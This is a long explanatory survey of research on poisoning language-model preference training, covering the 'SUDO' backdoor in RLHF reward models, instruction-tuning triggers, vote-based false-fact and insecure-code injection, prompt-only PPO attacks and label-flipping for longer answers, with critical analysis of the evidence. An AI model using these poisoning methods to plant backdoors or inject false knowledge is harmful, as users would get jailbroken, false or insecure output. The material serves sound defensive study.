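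Rando and Tramèr call the three strategies comparable, which seems fair. But results varied at low poisoning rates, which is a reason not to rely on any single number. Across both model sizes and all three strategies, accuracy at 0.5 percent poisoning ranged from 42.5 to 54.4 percent. The 212 poisoned examples always lowered accuracy seriously, but they didn't always reverse most verdicts.

### Why the policy was harder to corrupt

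A poisoned reward model can do harm only once it is used to train a policy, so Rando and Tramèr trained chatbots with PPO using the poisoned 7B reward models. They gave the chatbots 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger. They then removed the trigger from the prompts and had a clean reward model score the answers for harmlessness, so that any difference in scores came from the answers alone.

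The backdoor appeared at 5 percent poisoning, for policies of both sizes, and was stronger at 10 percent. At 4 percent, the sample answers in the paper are still refusals or evasions, even with the trigger "SUDO" in the prompt. Corrupting the policy therefore took about 2,100 comparisons, ten times as many as reversing most of the reward model's rankings. Adding the trigger had no effect on a model trained on clean data.

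The attacker neither writes nor labels the answers in this second stage, so training can reward a harmful answer only if the policy happens to produce one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that PPO uses 10,000 prompts and the starting model gives a harmful answer to one triggered prompt in ten. At 5 percent poisoning, 500 prompts contain the trigger, and at its initial rate the policy produces about 50 harmful answers that the reward model can reward. At 0.5 percent, it produces about five. Meanwhile, at least 9,500 other prompts train the same network to refuse, and the refusals carry over to triggered prompts until the policy learns to tell the two kinds apart.

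At low poisoning rates, the reward signal is also inconsistent. With 0.5 percent poisoning and the trigger present, the reward model still scored the harmless answer higher in 42.5 percent of test pairs, so it would often push the policy back towards refusing. That figure was 28.2 percent with 5 percent poisoning. This doesn't fully explain the threshold, because the 7B reward model was nearly as corrupt at 4 percent poisoning as at 5 percent, yet only the higher rate produced a working backdoor. Rando and Tramèr give one result for each rate and no measure of variation between runs, so "about 5 percent" describes the threshold better than "5 percent".

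In theory, the share of triggered prompts shouldn't matter, because the formula for the best policy under the PPO objective applies to each prompt separately. If harmful answers get higher rewards after the trigger, the best policy gives more of them after the trigger, whether such prompts make up a tenth of the training set or a thousandth. Real training stops well short of the best policy, so the policy's resistance to the backdoor depends partly on how long training runs. When Rando and Tramèr ran PPO for two passes over the prompts instead of one, the backdoor did appear at 3 percent, in a weaker form.

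They also suggest that the resistance arises because honest annotators disagree so often that RLHF has to tolerate wrong labels anyway. This explanation fits the evidence less well. Labels enter through the reward model, so a tolerance for wrong labels should appear there first, yet 212 bad labels were enough to corrupt that model.

The attack needed fewer poisoned examples when it targeted a single topic. When all the poisoned conversations were about murder, a poisoning rate of 3 percent was enough for the trigger to work on requests about murder, but the trigger had limited effect on other harmful topics.

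Rando and Tramèr also worried that a model trained only to be harmless might learn to avoid answering altogether, which could distort the results. In one run, at a 3 percent poisoning rate, they added helpfulness comparisons to the training, but the backdoor generalised no better.

The worry was reasonable, because these chatbots were not very good. The unpoisoned 7B model replied to some harmful requests with "Sorry, what?". In several of the printed samples, the models with 10 percent poisoning answered harmful requests that lacked the trigger with only an ellipsis. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their RLHF setup was brittle and sometimes produced useless text. Their evidence that the backdoor is hard to notice is that average harmlessness on clean prompts held up as poisoning increased. But an ellipsis is harmless too, and a developer who tested whether the model was useful would have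 had good reason to look more closely.

### Supervised fine-tuning and narrower backdoors

Rando and Tramèr argue that RLHF itself makes the backdoor universal. To test this, they trained 7B models on the same poisoned data using only SFT, at the 5 and 10 percent poisoning rates that had worked with PPO. The trigger did not make these models comply with kinds of requests they had not seen in training.

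Narrower backdoors are easier to plant through SFT. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues studied a form of SFT in which a model learns many tasks, each introduced by a written instruction. They used versions of T5, an older Google language model, with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. Their trigger was a phrase that people might write for ordinary reasons, such as "James Bond".

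In the first of their two attacks, Wan and colleagues labelled negative sentences that mentioned James Bond as positive and added them to the training data. After 100 such examples, a model with 3 billion parameters classified 92.8 percent of negative test sentences about James Bond as positive. The 13 test tasks were all new to the model. Some involved judging reviews and others spotting hate speech or personal attacks, so a poisoned model used as a moderator would have let through abuse that mentioned James Bond. The attack worked even when the trigger was an insult, "this talentless actor". When the researchers used only correctly labelled examples, which a human checker would approve, the error rate was still 55.6 percent.

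The training set was small, with ten datasets of about 500 examples each, so the hundred poisoned examples made up around 2 percent of it.

The second attack made the model useless whenever the phrase appeared. When asked to summarise or translate a text that mentioned James Bond, the model typically returned only a character or two. The attack did much more damage when the poisoned examples covered more tasks. When Wan and colleagues put 756 of them into two training tasks, performance on new tasks fell by 10.6 points when the phrase appeared, slightly more than the 8.1 points that an unpoisoned model lost. When they spread the same number over 36 tasks, the loss was at least 42.9 points. The murder experiment also suggests that poison covering one subject tends not to affect others.

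These attackers had more control than Rando and Tramèr's annotator, and an easier goal. They wrote both the text and the correct response to it, and the model trained directly on those responses. The model learned only to associate a phrase with a positive label or a broken output. A universal jailbreak backdoor has to make the model give a different detailed answer to every harmful request, despite its safety training.

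SFT may, however, be able to produce a broad backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 90 of the 4,500 refusals in their SFT data (2 percent) by adding a trigger sentence and replacing the refusal with a compliant answer. After SFT, their models complied with more than 90 percent of harmful test requests that contained the trigger, but subsequent preference training on clean data reduced this to almost zero.

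The quality of the poisoned answers probably explains much of the difference. Sanderson and colleagues trained on answers that did what the user asked, while Rando and Tramèr had to use the worse of two existing answers, which was often not very harmful. The test requests in the newer study also came from the same collection as the training requests, so it is a weaker test of whether the backdoor works on new subjects. Rando and Tramèr's result still shows that mislabelled comparisons make poor SFT poison, but not that a universal backdoor needs RLHF.

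### What the attack takes for granted

The attack depends heavily on the reuse of prompts in PPO, an assumption that Rando and Tramèr describe as crucial. If a developer took the PPO prompts from somewhere else, the trigger would never appear at that stage. The reward model would still contain the reversal, but the policy would not be trained to respond to the trigger. However, if the PPO prompts came from users, as they did for InstructGPT, an attacker with an account could submit prompts containing the trigger without relying on prompt reuse.

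They also assume that nobody checks the labels. Harmful prompts would not look suspicious in this dataset, since Anthropic asked its annotators to write them, and wrong-looking labels are common in any preference data. The trigger is easier to spot. If 5 percent of the data were poisoned, a random sample of 500 comparisons would contain about 25 prompts ending in the same odd word, and a reviewer who read them would probably notice. At 0.5 percent, the sample would contain two or three. Sanderson and colleagues used an ordinary English sentence as their trigger, which would be harder to notice at either rate.

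Another limitation is that the answers came from the models Anthropic used in 2022, not from the LLaMA-2 models under attack. This could bias the result in either direction. A real annotator could watch how the model responds and write prompts that produce a large difference between its two answers, which the simulated attacker could not do. But a real annotator might also find that both answers are refusals, leaving nothing harmful to choose.

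That second problem is worse for a chat user, because a released model has been trained to refuse. The number of comparisons needed is also an obstacle. Rando and Tramèr say that poisoning 5 percent of comparisons might be impractical, and even in their small dataset this meant about 2,100 dishonest choices. Their result is much better evidence of what a corrupt annotator or group of annotators could do than of what a chatbot user could do with the feedback buttons.

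The SFT stage in these experiments also used the poisoned data, so the policy had trained on the attacker's preferred answers, with the trigger in the prompt, before PPO began. This should help the attack a good deal, because it makes the policy more likely to produce the harmful answers that PPO then rewards. Rando and Tramèr state in a footnote that the attack works even with clean SFT data, but they give no figures.

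### Results on newer models

At least two groups have since run versions of the attack on newer models with the same Anthropic data. Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, poisoned only comparisons whose prompts concerned violence, so their attack resembles the murder experiment more than the universal one. They trained most of their models with DPO, after SFT on data they had also poisoned. The trigger "SUDO" led Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model from 2024, to give harmful answers to 71.0 percent of violent test prompts at 1 percent poisoning and 87.4 percent at 10 percent. Another model, GPT-4.1, judged which answers were harmful.

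These numbers overstate the trigger's effect. Dutta and colleagues also tested the "SUDO" models on violent prompts that ended instead in an angry sentence not used in the poisoning. At 1 percent poisoning, Llama-3.1-8B still gave harmful answers to 47.8 percent of them. The anger itself may have affected the model, so this baseline is imperfect, but it suggests that the trigger accounts for about 23 of the 71 percentage points. A commercial chatbot that refuses reliably would be harder to attack, but the experiment gives little indication of how much harder.

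They were mainly interested in using angry sentences as the trigger, rather than a secret word. After they poisoned prompts with many different angry sentences, angry sentences the model had never seen also set off the backdoor. With 2,000 different sentences and 10 percent poisoning, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 85.6 percent of violent prompts with a new angry sentence, compared with 51.2 percent for the "SUDO" version of the model. Furious users asking about violence would activate such a backdoor without needing to know that it exists. It would also be harder to find by looking for a repeated word, since each sentence appears only a few times in the data.

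Results for PPO on newer models conflict. Dutta and colleagues report about 62 percent success with "SUDO" at 1 percent poisoning, while Sanderson and colleagues found almost none at 5 percent unless they also poisoned the SFT data. Neither group tested a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so Rando and Tramèr's finding that size gave no protection still rests on their comparison of 7B and 13B models, both with a 7B reward model.

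Many developers now also train models by reinforcement learning without a reward model, on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer and nobody's preferences are involved. According to *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), a small amount of poisoned data in this kind of training can also plant a trigger that bypasses a model's safety training.

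## What an ordinary user can teach with prompts and votes alone

A chat user must first get the model to produce a bad answer, whereas the annotator in the "SUDO" experiments started with bad answers to choose from.

If the attacker made up the claim, nothing would lead the model to produce it, no matter how many times someone asks the plain question.

An attacker can get a chatbot to repeat most harmless sentences by asking, but upvoting the repeated sentence teaches the model little. The upvote mostly rewards the model for following the instruction, which it already does.

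### A random choice between two statements

Hillel and colleagues avoid both problems by having the attacker's prompt supply a true statement and a false one and ask the model to reply with either at random. Their main example is an invented animal called the "wag". In one prompt, the true statement is that Wag is a dog-walking app and the false one is that a wag is an animal from the African jungle. The attacker upvotes the false statement when it appears, and may also downvote the true one.

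Either reply follows the instruction, so the votes can only reward one statement over the other, not obedience. The attacker hopes that this preference will persist when somebody else asks what a wag is without instructing the model to choose.

Models follow such prompts fairly well. On a 2026 workshop poster, Hillel and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the false statement 43 percent of the time, the open model Qwen 2.5 47 percent, and Zephyr-7B, a small open chatbot, 68 percent. At those rates, getting 200 false answers would take about 470 conversations with GPT-5 or 290 with Zephyr. An attacker can also use the conversations that produce the true statement, by downvoting it.

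GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but it was a carefully trained commercial product, so getting a model to produce harmless-sounding claims is probably not much of an obstacle. Dangerous instructions may be harder to elicit, because the attacker would have to write them into the prompt, and a model that refuses to explain something may also refuse to offer the explanation as one of two options.

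### Three conditions for a useful vote

Hillel and colleagues set out three conditions that a good poisoned example should meet:

1. The attacker's prompt resembles the target question, so that training on one affects the answer to the other.
2. The prompt gives the false answer a real chance of appearing.
3. The false answer is not certain to appear, because training could then raise its probability no further.

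The last condition matters, even though certainty would make the votes easiest to collect. An idealised model, which is not from the paper, shows why.

Suppose the policy can give only two answers to the attacker's prompt. It gives the false one with probability p, and training controls p through a single number s, with p = σ(s). An upvote on the false answer raises s in proportion to 1 − p, the room left for improvement. The false answer appears, and earns its upvote, in a fraction p of attempts. The expected update from one attempt is therefore proportional to

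p · (1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99, so an attacker needs about 25 attempts at p = 0.99 to match one at p = 0.5. The product is also about 0.01 when p = 0.01, because each upvote has almost its full effect but the attacker can upvote in only one of every 100 attempts. Downvoting the true answer contributes the same product again, because that answer appears in a fraction 1 − p of attempts and the downvote moves s in proportion to p.

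The chance p determines how long the attacker has to work to collect upvotes. Once the attacker has them, how much the model learns from each one depends only on 1 − p.

Research on reinforcement learning finds a similar pattern under more realistic assumptions. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that the expected update from a prompt shrinks towards zero when the model's sampled answers all earn nearly the same reward, even if that reward is low. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a lower bound on learning that is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the model solves a given problem. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same product raised to the power 1.5. Both expressions peak at p = 0.5, but the second falls faster, and at p = 0.99 it is less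 than a hundredth of its peak.

All three works analyse training in which the model samples new answers and a reward function scores them, as in PPO. KTO, which Hillel's team used for most of its experiments, trains on stored answers instead. The theory therefore makes the reasoning behind the attack plausible but does not prove that it applies to KTO.

### Picking the false statement from a pair

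To test the attack, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr on 2,000 examples, 200 of them from the attacker. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and stood in for the votes of honest users. Zephyr had already been trained on that dataset, so these examples should have changed it very little.

A language model had added invented details to the basic claim, such as three tails or an ability to swim, so the votes favoured various false statements that all included that claim. One pass of KTO over the whole set took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

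The team then asked the model which of two statements about the subject was correct. They counted a success when the model gave the false statement a higher probability than the true one.

| What the attacker taught, and how | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact, using the random choice alone | 5% | 51% |
| Invented fact, using the random choice followed by the target question | 5% | 65% |
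| Invented fact, attached directly to the plain question by someone with access to the dataset | 5% | 97% |
| False financial news, using prompts and votes | 34% | 80.7% |

Adding the target question made the attacker's prompt more like one a victim would type, so the 14-point gain fits the similarity condition. The 97 percent figure is for an attacker who can edit the dataset. That attacker doesn't need the random choice, so what the model learns doesn't have to carry over from an odd prompt to a normal one. The gap between 65 and 97 percent is roughly what an attacker loses by having to work through the chat window.

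The financial news consisted of four made-up headlines, including a 9 percent one-day fall in the S&P 500 share index and an emergency rise in US interest rates. Zephyr preferred the false headline about a third of the time even before the attack. Hillel and colleagues attribute this to a 7B model being fairly weak and prone to making things up. After the attack, the figure was 86.7 percent, according to their poster.

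A developer who looked only at benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning would probably not notice the attack. On a short test of this kind, Zephyr scored 63.2 percent before training, 62.9 percent after the attack with dataset access, and around 60 percent after the attacks by vote.

However, these two-option tests make the attack look more effective than it is. When a person asks a chatbot a question, the false statement is only one of many possible replies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model would give the true statement word for word once in a million answers and the false one once in 20 million. If training makes the false statement 40 times likelier, it becomes twice as likely as the true one, and the attack succeeds on the test. But a user would still see the false statement only once in 500,000 answers.

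Part of the rise could also come from the model having memorised particular wordings, because the test sentences may have appeared in training. The configuration printed in the appendix uses one file of false statements for both the training answers and the test options, although the paper also describes a split between training and test data.

### Repeating the claim when nobody offers it

For the 2026 version of the paper, Hillel and colleagues added open questions, such as what a wag is, and had GPT-4o score the replies. Each reply was rated from 0 to 1 for reproducing the planted claim and from 0 to 1 for subtler influence, such as an unexplained negative tone. The score was 0.7 times the first rating plus 0.3 times the second, and a score of at least 0.4 counted as a success for the attacker. Subtle influence could add at most 0.3, so a reply had to reproduce the claim to some degree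 to succeed.

On this test the attempt to plant facts mostly failed. At ordinary volumes of poison, the invented facts did not appear in open answers. When the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, a far larger share than an ordinary user would contribute, the invented facts appeared in only 16 percent of open answers. The poster reports even lower rates, with 11 percent for invented facts and 8 percent for false news at large volumes.

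The team also tried DPO, with success rates of 11 and 5 percent, which they call comparable to KTO's. That is fair only if they mean KTO's weak results on open questions. Hillel and colleagues conclude in the 2026 abstract that the vulnerability is not specific to one loss function. The DPO figures are rather weak support for this, and they don't reproduce the 65 percent from the two-option test.

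Insecure code was the exception. Hillel and colleagues taught the model to switch off a security check in Python code that contacts a cryptocurrency exchange. Without the check, someone in control of the network could pose as the exchange and read the traffic. After training, 60 percent of the model's open-ended answers had the flaw. In the 2025 version, training on 5,000 examples, 2,000 of them poisoned, raised the rate of insecure code on a two-option test from between 0 and 3 percent to 53 percent. That was ten times as many poisoned examples as the invented facts took in their two-option test.

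The attack on code probably succeeded because it required a smaller change in the model's behavior. The poisoned prompt opened with an ordinary programming request, much like one a victim would make, and the upvoted answer was ordinary except for one altered setting. The model only had to learn a different choice at a single point in text it would have written anyway, whereas describing a wag as an animal meant abandoning its usual answer from the first few words. The setting is also a standard option in a popular Python library, so the model had almost certainly seen it in training.

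The questions may have been part of the problem with the financial news. One printed example is a question about what the Federal Reserve is, and an emergency rate rise would be a strange reply. Someone who asked about recent interest-rate decisions might be more likely to get the false story.

The threat is therefore real but narrower than the two-option scores suggest. A false fact about an animal has to displace a whole answer before anyone sees it. A programmer may accept one altered line of code without noticing the change, and the rest of the program will run as expected.

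### When the instruction protects the model

Research with the opposite aim offers another explanation for the failure on open questions. Developers sometimes have to train on data that contains bad behaviour. If they add an instruction that asks for the behaviour during training, the model is less likely to show it later without the instruction.

Two papers from October 2025, both with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, describe this effect. The one subtitled *Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* includes the example of programs that pass one particular test without solving the problem. The researchers add a request for such a program to the prompt during training, then remove the request when people use the model.

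The wag prompt may accidentally give the model similar protection. It contains the false statement and asks for it about half the time, so the model can learn to link the statement with the instruction instead of with wags. The same paper proposes that an instruction protects better the more strongly it brings out the behaviour. If that holds here, wording that makes the false answer easier for the attacker to obtain also makes it less likely to reach other users.

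The protection doesn't erase what the model learned. The other *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), subtitled *Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time*, describes models trained on insecure code under an instruction to be malicious and evil. By default, these models showed almost none of the broader misbehaviour that such training can cause. The misbehaviour returned readily under instructions similar to the training one, and to some degree under instructions that only mentioned writing code, even secure code. An evaluator who asks only plain questions could therefore miss misbehaviour that a differently worded prompt would bring out, and the same may be true of the wag.

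Later results complicate the explanation. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Riché and Warncke attribute part of the effect to using any fixed prompt during training, and Wong and colleagues found only partial protection when models cheat in reinforcement learning. The link to the wag is still a conjecture, though a fairly natural one.

### Simulated votes and a revised paper

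Hillel and colleagues used a program to create their training data. According to the appendix, it paired up questions, true statements and false statements from prepared files and assigned the votes by a fixed rule. The researchers did not collect the data by chatting with a model and voting on its answers, so the votes are best understood as a simulation of what a user could have collected.

This shortcut probably matters little for the invented facts, because a model that follows the attacker's prompt repeats one of the two supplied statements word for word, so the resulting training examples would look the same. The separate sampling test, in which GPT-5 gave the false statement 43 percent of the time, supports this. The shortcut matters more for code, because the prompt only describes the flaw. A real attacker would have to vote on whatever program the model wrote, including programs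 that didn't work or lacked the flaw.

The training experiments measure what a model can learn from votes that have already been collected. They do not cover the work of collecting the votes or anything a company might do to them before training. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial providers may already have filters that stop such an attack.

The conclusions also changed somewhat between versions. The 2025 paper is subtitled *Exploiting User Feedback for Unauthorized Knowledge Injection to All Users*. It covers one model, one training method, two invented entities, four headlines and one coding flaw, and Hillel and colleagues list this small scale as a limitation. They still wrote that the model would sometimes use its knowledge of wags in contexts very different from the attacker's prompt, though two-option tests are weak evidence for that.

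In the 2026 version, subtitled *Characterizing the Fragility of RLHF Against Unprivileged Knowledge Injection*, Hillel and colleagues add DPO, the open questions and the sampling test. These additions make this version the better guide to what a user can do. They also make the attack on facts look much weaker, though the abstract still calls the changes to the model's knowledge durable. The new subtitle mentions RLHF, but the reported results come from KTO and DPO, which train the policy without a separate reward model.

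### Prompts without votes

An attacker may be able to do some damage without voting at all. In September 2024, Chen and colleagues published a prompt-only attack on PPO that exploits the mistakes of an unpoisoned reward model. They looked for prompts that lead to toxic answers the reward model still scores highly, and put the same trigger in all of them. Training on these prompts with PPO should then make the policy more toxic whenever the trigger appears.

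The main trigger was the name of a political figure. Submitting random prompts containing the name would probably not have worked, because the name tended to lower the reward. The team instead used GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, to prepare their prompts without access to the model under attack. In one method, they selected existing prompts for which GPT-2's answers scored high on both toxicity and reward. In the other, they generated prompts that contained a toxic sentence and used an automated search to find a prefix that made GPT-2 repeat it.

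Chen and colleagues ran both versions against the 7B chat model of LLaMA-2. They then gave the trained model toxic comments from Wikipedia as prompts, with and without the trigger, and had a separate classifier score the toxicity of its answers. Before the attack, the model averaged 0.079 without the trigger and 0.074 with it.

| Poisoning rate | Selected prompts, no trigger | Selected prompts, with trigger | Generated prompts, no trigger | Generated prompts, with trigger |
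|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.109 | 0.138 | 0.078 | 0.254 |
| 5% | 0.156 | 0.169 | 0.131 | 0.179 |
| 10% | 0.120 | 0.168 | 0.134 | 0.184 |
| 20% | 0.079 | 0.203 | 0.129 | 0.232 |
| 50% | 0.136 | 0.204 | 0.139 | 0.217 |

According to the headline claim, the trigger raised toxicity by 26.5 percent for selected prompts and 226.9 percent for generated prompts when ten malicious users supplied 1 percent of the data. Both figures come from the top row.

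The trigger raised the score in all ten comparisons, so it probably has some effect, but the size of that effect is much less certain. With generated prompts, the increase fell from 226.9 percent at 1 percent poisoning to 36.2 percent at 5 percent poisoning, and it never returned to its earlier level. More poisoning would normally do more harm, or at least not so much less. Chen and colleagues give no measure of variation between runs, and the 226.9 percent figure is partly due to an unusually low score without the trigger, so it is weak evidence of the effect's size.

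Chen and colleagues used better controls in their experiments on smaller versions of GPT-Neo, an open imitation of GPT-3. They compared their attack with training on clean prompts and with training on random prompts that contained the trigger. With everyday dialogue as the training data, the 2.7B model's toxicity on triggered prompts was 0.056 after clean training, 0.130 with random prompts, 0.201 with selected prompts and 0.252 with generated ones.

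That is the order expected from the attack. But the same model had scored 0.260 before any of this training, so the attack had mostly stopped PPO from making answers to prompts with that name less toxic, rather than making the model more toxic than it was originally. The order did not hold for the 1.3B model, where random prompts led to more toxicity (0.256) than selected prompts (0.235) or generated ones (0.199).

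The attack worked better when Chen and colleagues changed the trigger to "USA", "China" or "iPhone". Generated prompts raised toxicity by 24 to 89 percent relative to the same model without the trigger, and selected prompts raised it by 17 to 36 percent. Random prompts lowered toxicity for "USA" and "China" and barely changed it for "iPhone".

The figure of two to ten users is an estimate based on InstructGPT, where the average user had contributed about 38 prompts. It was not tested with a real group of users. One percent of a training set of 4,000 prompts is 40, which two such users could supply. One percent of 20,000 is 200, which would take about six. The estimate is reasonable for training sets of that size if the developer uses everything the attackers submit.

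The reward models may be a bigger weakness in the evidence. Chen and colleagues used small classifiers that detect hate speech, toxic comments or positive sentiment, and PPO rewarded whatever text the classifier rated favourably. An answer counted as toxic but well rewarded when two classifiers disagreed about it, and either could have been wrong. A large reward model trained on people's preferences would make different mistakes. The team acknowledges that the attack works only to the extent that the reward model fails to recognise toxic text.

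The generated prompts also seem to conflict with the condition that the wanted answer should not be certain. Chen and colleagues got GPT-2 to repeat the toxic sentence every time, and they wanted the target model to be just as consistent throughout training. The theorem by Razin and colleagues, which covers PPO, implies that a model learns almost nothing from a prompt if all its answers earn the same reward. The prompts may have had an effect partly because they transferred imperfectly and the target model also gave other answers, which earned different rewards.

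Refusals are another obstacle. Chen and colleagues expect a model such as ChatGPT to reject many of their prompts, and they expect that finding enough usable ones would require collecting a lot of data. However, discarding every thumbs-up and thumbs-down would not stop the attack.

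## Shifting a model's behaviour without a trigger

A secret trigger is no use to an attacker who wants to affect every user, because ordinary users never type it. Such an attacker might be a company that wants a chatbot to praise its products, or a vandal who wants to make the chatbot less safe. Their dishonest votes compete with honest votes on the same kinds of question, so they usually need far more of them than an attacker who uses a trigger.

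### How many votes it takes to reverse a preference

Suppose many people rate the same pair of answers. The honest raters all choose the correct answer, and a share e of the raters are attackers who choose the wrong one. Let m be the margin, meaning the reward model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one. The average loss per vote is

−(1 − e) · log σ(m) − e · log σ(−m)

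This is smallest when σ(m) = 1 − e, so that the predicted share of votes for the correct answer matches the actual share. Solving for m gives

m = log( (1 − e) / e )

The last column of the table applies this margin to the question about cooked rice, where the starting model says "two weeks" once in 100 answers. The calculation assumes that training reaches the best possible policy with β = 1.

| Attackers' share of raters | Margin for the correct answer | How often the trained policy gives the wrong answer |
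|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.60 | 1 in 9,800 |
| 5% | 2.94 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 25% | 1.10 | 1 in 300 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 1 in 150 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 in 100 |
| 75% | −1.10 | 1 in 34 |

Even when a quarter of the raters are dishonest, training cuts the wrong answer to about a third of its starting frequency. The attackers weaken the effect of training, but they need more than half the votes to make the wrong answer more common.

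When the trigger is secret, only the attacker votes on prompts that contain it. For those prompts e is 1, even if the attacker supplies only one vote in a thousand overall. The formula then has no finite solution, because there are no honest votes to stop the margin from growing in the attacker's favour. Honest votes on other prompts still have an indirect effect, since the same network has to learn to treat triggered prompts differently.

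If an attacker needs a fixed share of the votes, the number needed grows with the dataset. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) reports this pattern on public leaderboards, where the number of manipulations needed to raise a chatbot's rank grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. These leaderboards use similar mathematics to rank chatbots by users' votes, but they don't train a model.

### Where the calculation fails

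The calculation concerns votes on one comparison, so it depends on the attackers' share of the votes on their subject. Suppose a dataset of a million votes includes only 40 about a small regional airline. An attacker who adds 41 votes has a majority on that subject with about 0.004 percent of the data. Invented facts are the extreme case, since nobody else votes on them. Even then, a majority may not be enough. Hillel and colleagues found that their model rarely repeated the planted facts in open answers.

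Honest raters also disagree. If attackers make up a share e of all raters and a share q of the honest raters prefers the correct answer, that answer gets (1 − e) · q of the votes, and the attackers win once this falls below one half. They need to be about 44 percent of the raters when q is 0.9 and 17 percent when q is 0.6, while a single attacker is enough when honest raters are evenly split.

A slight bias in feedback can matter if it recurs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which concerns raters whose condition affects their judgement, gives the example of a preference that moves from 50 to 53 percent. Attackers who made up 6 percent of the raters could cause the same change. The change adds only 0.12 points of margin on one pair of answers, but across a whole class of prompts it consistently favours one kind of answer.

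A third problem is that preference datasets rarely contain many votes on the same pair. Honest labels outnumber poisoned ones only across similar comparisons, and the reward model's features determine which comparisons count as similar. If a crude reward model scores answers by length alone, training sets one number, the reward per word, and each comparison affects that number in proportion to the difference in length. Flipping one label where the answers differ by 200 words then has the same effect as flipping ten labels where they differ by 20.

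In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this. Their reward model computes a weighted sum of n fixed features. The labels influence its training only through n totals, one for each feature, so two sets of labels with the same totals produce the same reward model. If there are far more comparisons than features, many different sets of flips have the same effect, and an attacker can look for the smallest. The researchers do this with standard optimization software, which can find a version of an existing attack that needs fewer flips.

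Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study label-flipping attacks on a simplified form of DPO. Flipping a preference label shifts the training signal by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far, so the attacker has to find the fewest flips whose shifts add up to the desired one. They also derive conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed.

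The attacker in these results is in a better position than a chat user would be. Kusaka's attacker can see the whole labelled dataset and, in the theory, can adjust the probability of each label by any amount, while a user with a thumbs-down button can do neither.

### General harmfulness, with and without a trigger

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of triggered and untriggered attacks in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*. They used the same 42,537 harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic as Rando and Tramèr, but trained their models with DPO. Their triggered attack followed Rando and Tramèr's method, and their untriggered attack only flipped the labels. A clean reward model and GPT-4 then judged the trained models' answers to 200 test prompts.

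Shifting the behaviour of Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, without a trigger took a very large amount of poisoned data. Flipping a carefully chosen 25 percent of the labels, about 10,600 comparisons, had the same effect as flipping a random 50 percent. Random poisoning with a trigger was significantly more effective than even carefully chosen poisoning without one, and it became effective when about 4 to 5 percent of the data was poisoned.

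The 50 percent figure is roughly what the majority calculation would predict. If someone flips half the labels at random, the labels no longer contain any information about which answers are harmful. A model trained on them has probably failed to learn to be safe rather than learned to be harmful. The reward-model test can't distinguish the two, because it compares the poisoned model with one that received proper safety training. An attacker who chose which labels to flip could get the same effect with half as many flips, but that was still a quarter of the dataset, which Pathmanathan and colleagues call impractical in the real world.

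General harmfulness is also about the hardest goal an attacker could choose with these data. The preferred answer in the dataset is the less harmful one, so the honest labels counteracted the attack. An attack is easier when honest raters have no strong opinion about the behaviour.

### Longer answers

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, set out to make a model's answers longer. Many companies charge for language models by the token, so longer answers cost users money. Their method, RankPoison, chooses which labels to flip in three steps:

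1. Find the comparisons in which people preferred the shorter answer.
2. Keep those in which a clean reward model gives the two answers similar scores, so that flipping the label does little damage to safety training.
3. Flip the ones with the largest difference in length.

Wang and colleagues applied this to PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 330,000 entries, using only its harmlessness labels. They flipped 5 percent of the labels, trained a reward model on the result and used PPO to train LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. They left the prompts, answers and SFT data unchanged.

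| | No poisoning | Random flips | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores the longer answer higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Average length of the policy's answers, in tokens | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Policy's answer is longer than the unpoisoned model's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Policy's answer is harmful | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

The "random" flips were random only among comparisons in which people had preferred the shorter answer, so they also favoured length.

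The top row shows how 5 percent could be enough. The clean reward model scored shorter answers slightly higher, perhaps because refusals tend to be short. RankPoison removed that preference without making the model strongly favour longer answers, yet the policy's answers still became 36 percent longer. The attack only had to weaken a preference learned from honest feedback, which takes far fewer votes than reversing it.

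The effect was much larger with exclamation marks. Wang and colleagues flipped 5 percent of the labels to favour answers with more of them, and the marks then appeared in the model's answers at a rate of 76.3 percent, compared with 1.7 percent without poisoning. The annotators had been judging safety, so they had little reason to favour or reject an answer for its punctuation.

At 1 percent poisoning, choosing the flips with RankPoison no longer gave a clear advantage over picking them at random. RankPoison also assumes that the attacker can read the whole dataset. The attacker may not need a clean reward model for the second step, since a public safety classifier worked about as well.

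Wang and colleagues also tried a version with a trigger, flipping labels only on questions that began with "How". The poisoned model gave longer answers than the unpoisoned model to 70.2 percent of "How" questions and 54.4 percent of other prompts. Honest users often set off the behaviour because "How" is such a common word, and some of the effect spread to prompts without the trigger.

### Praise and criticism

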